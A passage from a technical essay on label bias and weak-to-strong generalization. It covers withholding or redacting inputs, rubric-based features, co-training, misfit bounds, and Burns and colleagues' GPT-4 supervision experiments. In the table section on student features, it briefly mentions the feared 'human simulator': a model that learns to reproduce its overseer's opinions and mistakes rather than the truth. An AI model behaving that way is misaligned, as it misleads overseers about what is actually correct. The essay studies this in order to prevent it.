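
If the neighbourhood affects behaviour strongly enough, the student does better when it can see the neighbourhood. With the other parameters still at 0.4, this happens once the effect reaches about 0.38, where the learned weight is twice the deserved one. The signs, however, are opposite only while the effect is below about 0.09. A developer who relied on the opposite-signs test alone would therefore miss most of the range in which leaving the neighbourhood out is better.

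### Two studies with real data

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then turned to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of earlier arrests. Another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The labels were real, but nobody has a record of who actually committed further crimes, so they simulated the true outcomes. The log-odds that a person reoffends were

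$$-1 - \frac{\text{age}}{100} + \frac{\text{earlier arrests}}{2} + \rho Z,$$

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The number ρ is the difference in log-odds between two people of the same age with the same record, one arrested in such a district and one elsewhere.

They varied ρ from −2 to 2 and compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random reoffender than to a random person who does not reoffend. The smaller model did better when ρ was negative, and the larger one did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The study therefore shows how much the choice depends on ρ, but since ρ cannot be determined from arrest data, the right choice for that county remains unknown.

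Their second study had a measure of the true outcome. Some American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care to those with the greatest medical needs, but the scores often predict future spending. Obermeyer and colleagues had found that this puts Black patients at a disadvantage, because unequal access to care means less is spent on them than on equally sick white patients. They released synthetic data that imitate the original records.

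Using these data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending. The larger used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The smaller used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of each model's highest-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the smaller model found more of these patients, and it also selected more Black patients.

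This is stronger evidence than the arrest study, because the improvement appears in recorded health rather than in assumed outcomes. It does not show which of the 22 extra predictors caused the harm. Past spending is an obvious candidate, since it predicts future spending partly because both depend on access to care. Some of the others might have been worth keeping.

### Choosing inputs without the true outcome

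Whether an input is worth including depends on how it relates to the label and to the true outcome, with the other inputs held fixed. Anyone with the training data can compute the first relation. Computing the second requires the true outcome, which is usually missing, and that is why the supervisor's labels are needed.

Testing on held-out labels doesn't help to choose inputs. With enough data, an extra input never increases the error on the labels, so the test favours keeping every input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining true outcomes for a subset of cases, since even a subset too small to train on can be useful for comparing sets of inputs. Failing that, they suggest simulating the true outcomes under a range of plausible assumptions, as in the arrest study. They also advise particular caution with inputs that have no direct bearing on the outcome, because these are likely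 to bring little improvement and may do harm.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) proposes criteria for reading label bias from a causal diagram, which can make the assumptions explicit. If the truth causes the label, as sickness causes spending, the label is unbiased with respect to a group when label and group are unrelated among people with the same true value. An arrow from group to label that bypasses the truth breaks this condition, as does a hidden common cause of group and label. If the label instead causes the truth, the label is unbiased when truth and group are unrelated among people with the same label.

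Mhasawade and colleagues had groups such as race in mind, but the same question applies to any input. For the teacher, we would ask whether length affects the scores of essays that deserve the same mark. An arrow from length to the score means the student may give length the wrong weight. The arrow doesn't show the size of the error, so we can't use it to determine whether the weight is more than twice what it should be. Mhasawade and colleagues also point out that we can't conclude from the diagram alone that a biased label will produce unequal predictions, because effects can cancel.

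They tested the idea on the same synthetic health data. With a model trained on spending without race, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk score. The white patients also had higher spending, so someone who looked only at spending might have thought that race should be an input. Adding race made spending equal at the 55th percentile of risk, where doctors start to consider patients for the programme, but it also widened the gap in chronic conditions.

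This check treats the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased measure of health. People with poor access to care may have more undiagnosed conditions, in which case the true gap is probably even larger. In their simulations, Mhasawade and colleagues found that a noisier unbiased label revealed less of the problem, so a small gap on a noisy check is only weak evidence that the problem is small. Their approach requires enough knowledge to draw the diagram and at least one unbiased label to compare with the others.

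*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) considers how to evaluate a model when its target is unobservable but has several reasonable proxies. Using only one proxy is risky because the result can depend heavily on which one the developer chose, and a model may pass while strongly predicting something it should not predict. The paper therefore adds an impermissible outcome to the evaluation data. A school could compare its student's predictions with the scores of several other teachers, and also with length.

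### The case for withholding

Withholding a cue takes little effort, and the developer does not need to know exactly how large the supervisor's mistake is. It works best when the cue accounts for most of the errors and the remaining inputs still carry plenty of information about the truth.

Labels from simple rules often meet both conditions. Lang and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels a review as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that sees which words occur can reproduce these labels perfectly by giving those two words large weights and ignoring the rest. It then repeats the rule's mistakes and has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word.

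*Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) tested the obvious remedy on news articles, forum posts and film reviews. A rule assigned a topic to each document that contained one of a few seed words. It filed a forum post about pointless car options under computers because the post mentioned power windows and "windows" was a seed word for computers.

They deleted the matching seed words from the documents, trained a classifier on what remained, and used its confidence to pick the half of the labels most likely to be right. They then trained the final classifier with those labels. On *New York Times* articles sorted into 26 fine-grained topics, where 32% of the rule's labels were wrong, deleting the seed words raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all topics equally, by about 20 points compared with the same procedure on the full text.

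The rule's mistakes did more harm than random mistakes at the same rates because the text revealed where they were. Dong and colleagues also made a set of labels with the same error rates for every topic, but chose at random which documents to mislabel. A classifier trained on the full text with these labels had reliable confidence scores.

Deleting most of the words at random works about as well as deleting the seed words, and it can be done when the seed words are unknown. But when Dong and colleagues tried random deletion with labels based on the similarity between a language model's representations, they saw no significant improvement. They suspect this is because no particular words had produced those labels.

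There can also be a legal reason to withhold an input. Mikhaeil and colleagues note that using membership in a protected group may violate the doctrine of "no disparate treatment", even to correct a bias.

### The case for keeping the input

A hidden cue still affects the labels, and the student may infer the cue from other inputs. Suppose the student in the first example sees the argument, the facts, and the number of paragraphs, which has a correlation of 0.9 with length and is unrelated to argument or facts. The student learns to give credit for paragraphs, and its squared error is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. Hiding length reduces the error by less than a fifth of what it would if no other input predicted length. With several such inputs, 0.9² is replaced by the share of the variance in length that they predict together. The full text of an essay predicts all of that variance, which is one reason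 a school might give its student a few rubric scores instead.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied this on seven datasets popular in fairness research. They changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data but not in the test data. They also varied how well the other inputs revealed group membership. Label bias combined with inputs that reveal group membership could do far more harm than underrepresenting the group in the training data, a problem that usually gets more attention.

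Their measure of how much the inputs reveal, the AUC of a second model trained to predict the hidden attribute from the remaining inputs, is also useful in practice. If the AUC is high, removing one column will probably achieve little. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) found the same problem in algorithms that select candidates for interviews. When the past decisions were highly biased, or the remaining data were strongly correlated with the hidden attribute, the algorithms recovered the bias from the correlated data after anonymization.

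Hiding an input can also shift its credit to an input the school wants to keep. Suppose the correlation between length and the quality of the argument is 0.5. A student that sees argument and facts but not length learns to predict 1.5a, because essays with better arguments tend to be longer and so get more undeserved credit. Its squared error is 1.25. The school would do better to let the student see length during training, then fix length at its average for every essay when the student makes predictions. The student then predicts a, with an error of 1. This works because length should earn no credit once the argument is known. If it should earn some, fixing it at the average would remove that too.

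Hiding the neighbourhood also leaves some bias in the arrest example where the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Heavy policing raises both earlier and later arrests, so the student gives earlier arrests a weight of 0.224, while a student trained on true behaviour would give them 0.16. The student trained on arrests therefore still overestimates crime in heavily policed neighbourhoods, though much less than one that sees the neighbourhood.

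Mikhaeil and colleagues used this example to argue for keeping the input and modelling the error. Their model treats behaviour as unobserved and describes how behaviour and neighbourhood both lead to arrests. It predicted behaviour better than either regression, whatever the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour, and about as well as a regression trained on true behaviour. Its errors were unrelated to the neighbourhood.

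But Mikhaeil and colleagues gave the model a great deal of help. Its structure matched the process that generated the data, and they assumed that one of the variances was known. They also supplied good initial estimates of two effects that the data could not determine: the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour and the effect of behaviour on arrests. Wrong values for either made the predictions less accurate, and a wrong value for the neighbourhood effect also brought back the systematic errors. They acknowledge that the true relation between policing and crime is virtually impossible to measure.

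Diabetes is a more favourable case, because surveys that test people's blood sugar show how many cases go undiagnosed. Leaving insurance status out of a regression trained on diagnoses improved its predictions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' argument would suggest. Mikhaeil and colleagues kept insurance status and used published rates of undiagnosed diabetes to set a higher threshold for diagnosis among the uninsured. Their model predicted the disease more accurately than the regressions with and without insurance status.

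The choice therefore depends on how much the developer knows about the error. To model it, the developer needs a numerical estimate, such as the share of cases that go undiagnosed in each group. To withhold the input, the developer needs only good reason to believe that the supervisor gives it the wrong sign or more than twice the weight it deserves, and a check that the remaining inputs don't reveal it. A developer who has neither the estimate nor good reason to believe this could train the student with and without the input and look at the cases where the predictions differ most, since true outcomes for those cases would be the most informative.

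## Removing a cue from text and other rich inputs

A developer can hide a cue in a table by deleting its column, but in a document the cue may be spread throughout the text. An applicant's gender shows in a first name and in the pronouns of a reference letter, and more faintly in hobbies, choice of degree and the referee's adjectives. If the developer deletes only the names and pronouns, a student model can still combine the fainter signs to infer gender.

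Suppose applications have 100 features of wording, each of which appears in 55% of men's applications and 45% of women's, independently of the others. Guessing an applicant's sex from any one feature is right 55% of the time. But men's applications contain 55 of the features on average and women's contain 45, so guessing from the count is right about 84% of the time. Deleting ten of the features lowers this only to 83%.

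Many models also convert a text into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its content. Usually no single number in the list stands for gender, so an embedding has no gender column to delete either.

### Four procedures

*Redaction* edits the text before the student reads it. A placeholder replaces the applicant's name, and "they" replaces "she".

*Orthogonalization* instead edits the embedding, with the aim of making it independent of gender. A simple version makes every number in the embedding uncorrelated with gender.

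*Marginalization* leaves the training alone and changes the prediction. For each application x, the developer writes a male version T(x, m) and a female version T(x, f), gets the student's prediction h for both, and averages them:

$$w\,h(T(x,m)) + (1-w)\,h(T(x,f)),$$

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. This is the counterpart for text of training a student on essay length and then fixing length at its average.

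In the fourth procedure, the developer lists the features that experts consider relevant, scores every document on them, and gives the student only those scores, instead of removing suspect content from the documents.

### An experiment with master's applications

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) compared all four procedures on 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as the truth and then added error to them. For each applicant, they drew a random number with mean b and standard deviation 1, which they added to a man's score or subtracted from a woman's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. When b was 2.5, men had an average advantage of 5 points over equally good women.

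The supervisor error e therefore averages b for men and −b for women. If π(X) is the probability that an applicant with inputs X is a man, the transmitted error is

$$E[e \mid X] = b\,\pi(X) - b\,(1-\pi(X)) = b\,(2\pi(X) - 1).$$

The student learns the error to the extent that its inputs reveal gender, whether or not gender is one of them.

To measure this, Isley and colleagues borrowed from studies of discrimination in which researchers send employers near-identical CVs under different names. They used language models to produce a male and a female version of each applicant's essays, CV and reference letters, with different names, pronouns, titles and gendered clubs. The *audit bias* is the average prediction for the male versions minus the average for the female versions. From the expression above, it equals

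$$\text{bias with true labels} + 2b \cdot E[\pi(T(X,m)) - \pi(T(X,f))].$$

The formula requires that, among applicants of the same gender, the error is unrelated to everything else in the application. The injected error meets this condition by design, but a real admissions officer's error might not.

The first student was a ridge regression on about 1,000 numbers, mostly from a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model. It received no explicit demographic fields, but a regression on the embeddings predicted gender with an AUC of 99.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Switching an application from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91 on average.

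With true labels, the student scored the female versions slightly higher, with an audit bias of −0.64 and a margin of error of 0.56. At b = 2.5, the formula gives −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, or about 3.9 points in favour of men, and the measured bias roughly followed the formula as b rose. At b = 2.5, admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions would have produced a class with almost no women. The average true score of the class would also have fallen, because weaker men would have taken the places of stronger women.

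### What redaction leaves behind

After redaction, a regression on the embeddings could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.3%. The audit cannot detect this because redaction makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the student gives both the same prediction and its audit bias is zero by construction. The student can still underrate women on average, because the remaining text often indicates the applicant's gender.

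A rough calculation suggests how much of the error still reaches the predictions. It assumes equal numbers of men and women, and that the evidence about gender is normally distributed within each group, with the same spread. The last column shows the gap that the injected error at b = 2.5 would then create between the average predictions for men and women. The last row is for the rubric scores described below.

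| Student inputs | AUC for predicting gender | Part of the 5-point gap that reaches the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the full text | 99.6% | about 4.5 |
| Embeddings of the redacted text | 81.3% | about 1.5 |
| Rubric scores | 61.7% | about 0.2 |

Under these assumptions, redaction removes two thirds of the damage. The AUCs come from simple regressions, and a more capable student might detect more signs of gender in the same text.

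### Why independence and averaging can go too far

If a representation is fully independent of gender, every decision that depends only on it is too, so women must make up the same share of admitted applicants as of all applicants. That is the right result if men and women are equally qualified. If the women who apply are stronger on average, orthogonalization removes their deserved advantage as well as the unfair penalty. Isley and colleagues add that orthogonalization may count as illegal gender balancing under American law. In their experiment, the orthogonalized student model admitted a lower-scoring class than the student model with rubric scores and still had a moderate audit bias.

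Marginalization guarantees an audit bias of zero if rewriting an application twice gives the same result as rewriting it once. It generally did better than redaction and orthogonalization, but it still admitted substantially fewer women and a much weaker class than the rubric did.

The trouble comes from the −0.64. A student trained on true scores can favour women even if the officers do not. Suppose the embeddings miss something that raises scores, such as details of past coursework, and women in this pool have more of it. Looking female then helps to predict the score, so a regression gives it credit. In general, the audit bias of a linear student is

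$$s'\alpha,$$

where s is the average change in each feature when an application switches from female to male, and α contains the student's coefficients. Any feature that both changes with the switch and helps to predict the score adds to the bias, even when the labels are perfect.

The officers' scores fit this explanation. Among applicants with the same rubric features, men scored 0.17 points higher than women (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41), so there is no sign that the officers favoured women as such. The credit for looking female reflected a reasonable guess about missing information, and marginalization removed it along with the injected error.

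Isley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Amazon's internal hiring tool, which penalized CVs that contained terms like "women's". They point out that a model could learn this penalty from unbiased hiring decisions if its inputs left out qualifications related to gender, although most accounts blame biased decisions in the training data.

### Building the input from a rubric

For the fourth procedure, Isley and colleagues worked with the programme's admissions staff. They first listed the facts required by the officers' scoring guide and had language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series extract them from every application. When a preliminary model's output differed sharply from the officers' judgements, they looked for relevant information missing from the list. They ended up with 396 features: 335 from transcripts, 39 from reference letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs.

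The student trained on these features had almost no audit bias at any value of b. It also admitted the class with the highest true scores and the best balance of men and women. On other measures of quality, such as previous grades and results on a standardized test, it was competitive but not always best.

They also trained a "kitchen sink" student on both the rubric features and the embeddings. This student and the one trained on embeddings alone had lower error than the rubric student when tested on the biased labels, but the rubric student had the lowest error of the three when tested on the true scores. A developer with only the biased labels would therefore have chosen the wrong inputs.

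Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem about extra inputs explains the result. If officers score only what the rubric records, the remaining text has no relation to the true score once the rubric is known, so adding it can only do harm.

The experiment favors the rubric in two ways, however. First, the officers' scores serve as the truth, and the rubric comes from the guide they used to produce those scores. Second, the injected error depends only on gender, which the rubric omits. The rubric student also selected the best class at b = 0, where neither gender had an advantage, so part of its lead comes from better information rather than from removing a cue.

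Isley and colleagues partly address the first problem by repeating the analysis for people who enrolled in 2024, using their first-year grades in core quantitative courses as the truth. The rubric student again selected people with better outcomes than the embedding student did, and the share of women changed much less as the injected bias grew. This check covers only people the programme had admitted.

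### When the cue is a legitimate feature

The most important limit that Isley and colleagues acknowledge is that biased labels can still distort the weights on features that belong in the rubric. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, 60% of women and 40% of men have done public service, and b is 2.5. An applicant with public service is then a man with probability 0.4, so the average error in that applicant's label is 2.5 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.5. For an applicant without it, the average error is +0.5. A student trained on this feature alone therefore gives public service a weight that is one point too low. The audit misses this error because changing names and pronouns does not change whether someone has done public service.

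To test the problem, they replaced the advantage for men with one for applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric records what applicants studied, so the student using it could learn this error directly. Its audit bias stayed near zero, and it admitted more women than the embedding student. But as the advantage grew, the true scores of the applicants it admitted fell, eventually below those of the applicants the embedding student admitted.

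Isley and colleagues made the test severe by exempting the three subject indicators from ridge regression's usual shrinkage in any model that included them, which allowed the rubric student to learn the undeserved credit in full. But the rubric offers no protection if the supervisor overvalues something that should count. A rubric that leaves out length would help with a teacher who overrates long essays, but if a teacher gives too much credit for correct spelling, a rubric that includes spelling would not help.

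The rubric scores can also contain errors. Most features hardly changed when the language model read the male version of an application instead of the female one, but some changed detectably. Isley and colleagues did not repeat the extraction with a second language model. Missing features seem to affect bias less than accuracy. With a random tenth of its inputs, the rubric student still had almost no audit bias, but the quality of its class rose as it received more inputs.

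Building a good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise. Isley and colleagues cite recent work in which language models generate the list of features themselves, though that research has mostly focused on interpretable models and learning from few examples rather than on biased labels. They also note that leaving out group membership can do harm where it carries real information, as in some medical predictions. They expect the method to work wherever experts can state their criteria, including in hiring and language model alignment, but their evidence comes from one programme.

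### Cues that occupy only a few words

Deletion works much better when only one or two words carry the cue, like the seed words of the labelling rule that Dong and colleagues studied. Random deletion also worked there, and their analysis of why shows that deletion's success depends heavily on how many words carry the cue.

Let a document contain n<sub>s</sub> seed words and n<sub>c</sub> other words that indicate its true topic, and delete each word with probability p. The chance that every seed word disappears while at least one useful word survives is

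$$p^{n_s}\,(1 - p^{n_c}),$$

which is largest when

$$p = \left(\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_c}\right)^{1/n_c}.$$

A typical item in one of the news datasets has about 27 useful words. With one seed word, the best policy is to delete 88% of the words, which succeeds 85% of the time. For a typical *New York Times* article, which has about 467 useful words, the best policy is to delete almost 99% of the text, which succeeds 98% of the time.

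The same formula shows why random deletion would do little to hide gender in an application. With 100 useful words, the best chance of success is 95% if one word carries the cue, 58% if 20 do, and 25% if 100 do.

Random deletion could also help by making it harder for the classifier to memorize its training data. To test this, Dong and colleagues deleted words at random but always kept the seed words. The results were significantly worse than with ordinary random deletion, although each document had only one or two more words. When they removed the seed words first, deleting more words at random improved the results only slightly. Removing the cue therefore accounts for much of the benefit of random deletion.

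On the short news items, random deletion nearly matched a classifier trained only on the documents the rule had labelled correctly, with a macro-F1 of 86.1 against 86.2. It fell much further short on *New York Times* articles with 26 topics, scoring 79.6 against 92.0.

### Labels from evidence the student never gets

A developer can also leave the student's input unchanged and take the labels from separate evidence, as with the doctor's X-rays and the student's blood tests. The theory behind that example comes from *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998). Blum and Mitchell classify web pages using two views, the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. They assume that either view would be enough to learn from, given enough labels.

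Suppose a rule labels pages as university courses by looking only at the links, X₁, and the student sees only the page, X₂. If the two views are independent among pages with the same true label Y, then the label W satisfies

$$P(W = 1 \mid Y, X_2) = P(W = 1 \mid Y).$$

Among course pages, and likewise among other pages, the words on the page do not help predict when the rule will be wrong. The rule may make the same mistake every time a link contains a certain phrase, but for a student without access to the links, those mistakes are random flips at a constant rate for each kind of page, which leave the student's predictions in the right order.

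In co-training, the predictions from each view enlarge the training set for the other. The page classifier can then label new pages for a link classifier, so the link classifier also trains on links with phrases that the original rule did not cover.

#### Radiology reports and images

Hospitals store scans with the reports doctors wrote about them, so each case comes with two views. In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2020), clinicians wrote simple rules for reading the reports. One rule marked a chest X-ray as abnormal if its report contained a word beginning with "pneumo". A statistical model estimated each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agreed, then combined their votes into a probability. For two of the tasks, a text model trained on these probabilities labeled the reports that no rule covered. The student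 was a neural network that took only the scan or signal as input, since a new patient has no report yet.

| Task | Training examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 50,000 | 20 |
| Abnormal knee X-rays | 30,000 | 18 |
| Bleeding on head CT scans | 4,000 | 7 |
| Seizure onset in brain-wave recordings | 30,000 | 11 |

On average, the students' AUC came within 1.75 points of that of networks trained on all the hand labels, which had taken years of physicians' time. They beat networks trained on a tenth of the hand labels by 10.25 points. The rules for each task took less than eight hours of a clinician's time. The results were weakest for seizures, where the student did about as well as a network trained on a tenth of the hand labels.

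The reports are only partly independent of the images. When a rule mislabels a report, perhaps because a doctor phrased something unusually, the error probably has little to do with the scan. When the doctor missed a faint abnormality, the error depends on the scan, and the student can learn to miss faint abnormalities too. The comparison with hand labels does not always separate these cases. For the head CT scans, the hand labels used in training also came from a person reading the reports, so the close match mainly shows that seven rules could label a report about as well as a person. The test labels were better because two radiology fellows had agreed on each one.

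#### Features that are unavailable after deployment

Google separated the two kinds of evidence for practical reasons. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes classifiers that must respond at low cost or in real time, while much of the company's knowledge is in sources too slow, expensive or private to use in production, such as large internal language-processing models and web crawler results. Engineers wrote labelling rules that used such sources, combined the rules' votes, and trained student classifiers on features that would be available after deployment.

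For one task, detecting a topic in content, a developer wrote ten rules that labelled 684,000 examples. A student model trained on those labels had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) 17.5% higher than a model trained on about 11,000 hand-labelled examples. Matching that score took roughly 80,000 hand labels. A second task, recognizing a category of products, used eight rules and 6.5 million examples, and the gain was 5.2%. In both tasks the student was also more accurate than the combined rules that supplied its labels.

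Including the rules that relied on sources unavailable to the student raised F1 by 36% in the first task and 68% in the second, so the extra sources improved the labels. Bach and colleagues did not compare this student with one that could see those sources, so the results don't show whether hiding them helped. Some of the other rules used keywords or web addresses, which the student may have been able to see.

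A third task, classifying events in real time, separated the views more cleanly, because none of the 140 label sources could run on the features the student received. The student found 58% more events of interest than one trained on a cruder combination of the same sources, which marked an event as positive if any source did. Again, the comparison tests how to combine the labels and doesn't show whether separating the views helps.

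Essay scores and preference judgments rarely come with a second view, because the supervisor and the student read the same text. A school could create one by labelling each essay with the pupil's mark in an oral exam on the same subject. The examiner would not see the essay's length, so a preference for long essays could not directly affect the labels. But the student would learn to predict how well the pupil speaks about the subject, which is not quite what the school wants to know.

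## What a pretrained student copies and what it filters out

When the supervisor and the student read the same text, the developer can't easily hide the supervisor's evidence from the student. The student may still fail to copy some of the supervisor's mistakes, because it can learn only what its features can express. A pretrained language model has already learned features from a great deal of other text, and a short fine-tuning run mostly changes how the model uses them.

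### Error the student cannot represent

In the simplest case, the student has a fixed set of features and learns one weight for each, as when a developer freezes a language model and trains a linear layer on top of it. With squared error and unlimited data, training on true outcomes finds the weighted sum of features closest to those outcomes. No choice of weights can reduce the remaining error, A.

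Training on the supervisor's labels adds the weighted sum that best fits the supervisor error e. This is the transmitted error, written Pe, where P means "take the best fit". The remainder, e − Pe, is the part the student filters out. Li and Cai show that

$$\text{student's error} = A + E[(Pe)^2],$$

$$\text{supervisor's error} = E[(Pe)^2] + E[(e - Pe)^2].$$

The cross terms vanish because the residual of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with everything the features can express. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when the filtered error is larger than the floor.

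Li and Cai give an example of two worlds where the floor is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5. The supervisor's largest errors lie in different directions in the two worlds.

| | Error the student can represent | Error it cannot represent | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Second world | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

In the second world, the student does worse than its supervisor. No one could tell which world they were in from the supervisor's accuracy alone.

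### Using evidence the supervisor lacked

In the earlier essay example, the deserved score is a + b, where a is the quality of the argument and b is the accuracy of the facts. The teacher's label is a + c + ε, where c is undeserved credit for length and ε is a random slip. The label's mean squared error is 3. A student that sees a and b separately learns to predict a and ignores b.

Now suppose the student has a single feature, the sum a + b. Pretraining has given it a general measure of quality that it cannot take apart. The weight it learns is

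$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a+b,\; a+c+\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(a+b)} = \frac{1}{2},$$

so it predicts (a + b)/2. It ranks every essay correctly, and its mean squared error is 0.5. The floor is zero, the transmitted error is −(a + b)/2, and the student filters out 2.5 of the teacher's 3.

This student gives credit for accurate facts, although the teacher could not check them and the scores contain no information about them. The student learns from the scores only that the feature is worth something, and because the feature combines facts with argument, the student credits both. If the school found out that the scale was half what it should be, it could double the predictions to get exactly the deserved scores.

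Giving the student more features makes it worse:

| Student's features | Learned prediction | Squared error on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | (a + b)/2 | 0.5 |
| a and b | a | 1 |
| a + b, and c | (a + b)/2 + c | 1.5 |
| a + b, and a + c | a + c | 2 |

With true labels, all four students would reach zero error. The feature a + c in the last row is the teacher's opinion without the slips. A student that has this feature puts all its weight on it and none on the measure of quality, which makes the student the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues feared.

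*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a related result for a nonlinear model. The student learns easy, task-specific features from the supervisor and relies on its broader pretraining for hard features that the supervisor cannot capture. The paper also shows that regularizing the student, which shrinks its weights, can compensate for too little regularization in the supervisor.

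Shrinkage brings back a cross term, so the identity above no longer holds in general. In an example from Li and Cai, the true value is 1 and the student halves whatever label it gets, so it predicts 0.5 if the supervisor correctly reports 1, but predicts the true value if the supervisor wrongly reports 2.

The best supervisor therefore depends on the student. Suppose a second teacher judges argument and facts correctly but also gives credit for neat handwriting, and this credit varies so much that the teacher's mean squared error is 9. The student whose only feature is a + b learns a weight of exactly 1 from this teacher and makes no errors. Li and Cai prove that weighting several supervisors by their own errors can produce arbitrarily many times as much error above the floor as the best weighting. They also prove that no one can determine a supervisor's value to a student from unlabelled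 data alone. In a synthetic test, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they did. They tested no real supervisors.

### Disagreement as a sign of improvement

A developer cannot see the filtered error directly, but can see how far the student's predictions end up from the labels it trained on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this distance the misfit and prove that

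$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

The theorem assumes squared error, a student that can represent the truth, and a convex set of possible students, meaning that the average of any two functions the student could learn is also one it could learn. Weighted sums of fixed features form a convex set. The proof is geometric. Training picks the point in the set closest to the labels, and the truth is also in the set, so the angle at the student's position between the labels and the truth is at least a right angle. The squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore at least the squared distance from the labels to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth. For the student with the feature a + b, the misfit is 2.5 and the bound is exact.

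If the student cannot represent the truth, its disagreement with the supervisor may come from its own error. When the supervisor is perfect, the misfit is A, and all of it is loss. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the roles of their weak and strong models, and the plot of gain against misfit became its mirror image. The same reversal occurred when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one, so the larger model was no longer the stronger.

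They also tested the theorem on three datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility. The student was a standard-size transformer pretrained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the supervisors were much smaller transformers pretrained for two. The gain was close to the misfit. For lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fats), the supervisor's error minus the misfit correctly identified the best of eight students. This difference was 0.90 for that student, but its actual error was 1.07, so the simple bound was too optimistic. Choosing a student this way also requires the supervisor's true error, and a developer with enough true labels to estimate that could use them to test the students directly.

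For yes-or-no labels, misfit is an even weaker guide to how much the student improves on its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40% of cases. The student copies three quarters of those mistakes and departs from the supervisor on 5% of the cases the supervisor got right. The student's error rate is then 33%, with 30 points from copied mistakes and 3 from new ones. The two disagree on 13% of cases, but the student's error rate is only 7 points lower than the supervisor's, because 3 points of the disagreement are new mistakes.

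### What happened with language models

Burns and colleagues ran the first large tests in 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between tasks.

| Task | PGR with plain training on the weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
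| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Preference comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Preference comparisons are the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, and there the students recovered least.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have agreed with some wrong answers. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

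On the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors first became more accurate and then less accurate, well before they had seen all the training data once. They were learning the supervisor's systematic errors rather than memorizing particular examples, since each example was new to them. Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on preferences and 15 on the language datasets, but identifying that point requires true labels. On the language datasets, stopping when students best fit held-out weak labels still left PGR 10 points below its value at the best stopping point.

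Burns and colleagues found a partial remedy in a *confidence loss*, an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. It slightly reduced the performance of smaller students. The method relies on the student's confident answers being better than the supervisor's, so it could entrench a bias the student already has.

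Training the student first on the conversations, without any information about which response people preferred, raised PGR on preferences by 10 to 20 points. In terms of the essay example, this extra training may have made a feature like a + b more prominent before the student saw any flawed labels.

Fine-tuning on flawed labels can also improve a model's features while leaving errors in its answers. On a subset of the language datasets, a linear layer trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's features and 78% using the model's features after fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

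Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images, which avoids the concern that pretraining on people's writing had made the right answers easy to find. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label the training data for linear layers on top of two models pretrained without class labels. These students reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 58% and 42% respectively.

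### The same accuracy with different errors

If the theory is right, two equally accurate supervisors should produce different students when one supervisor's errors are easier to represent. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix.

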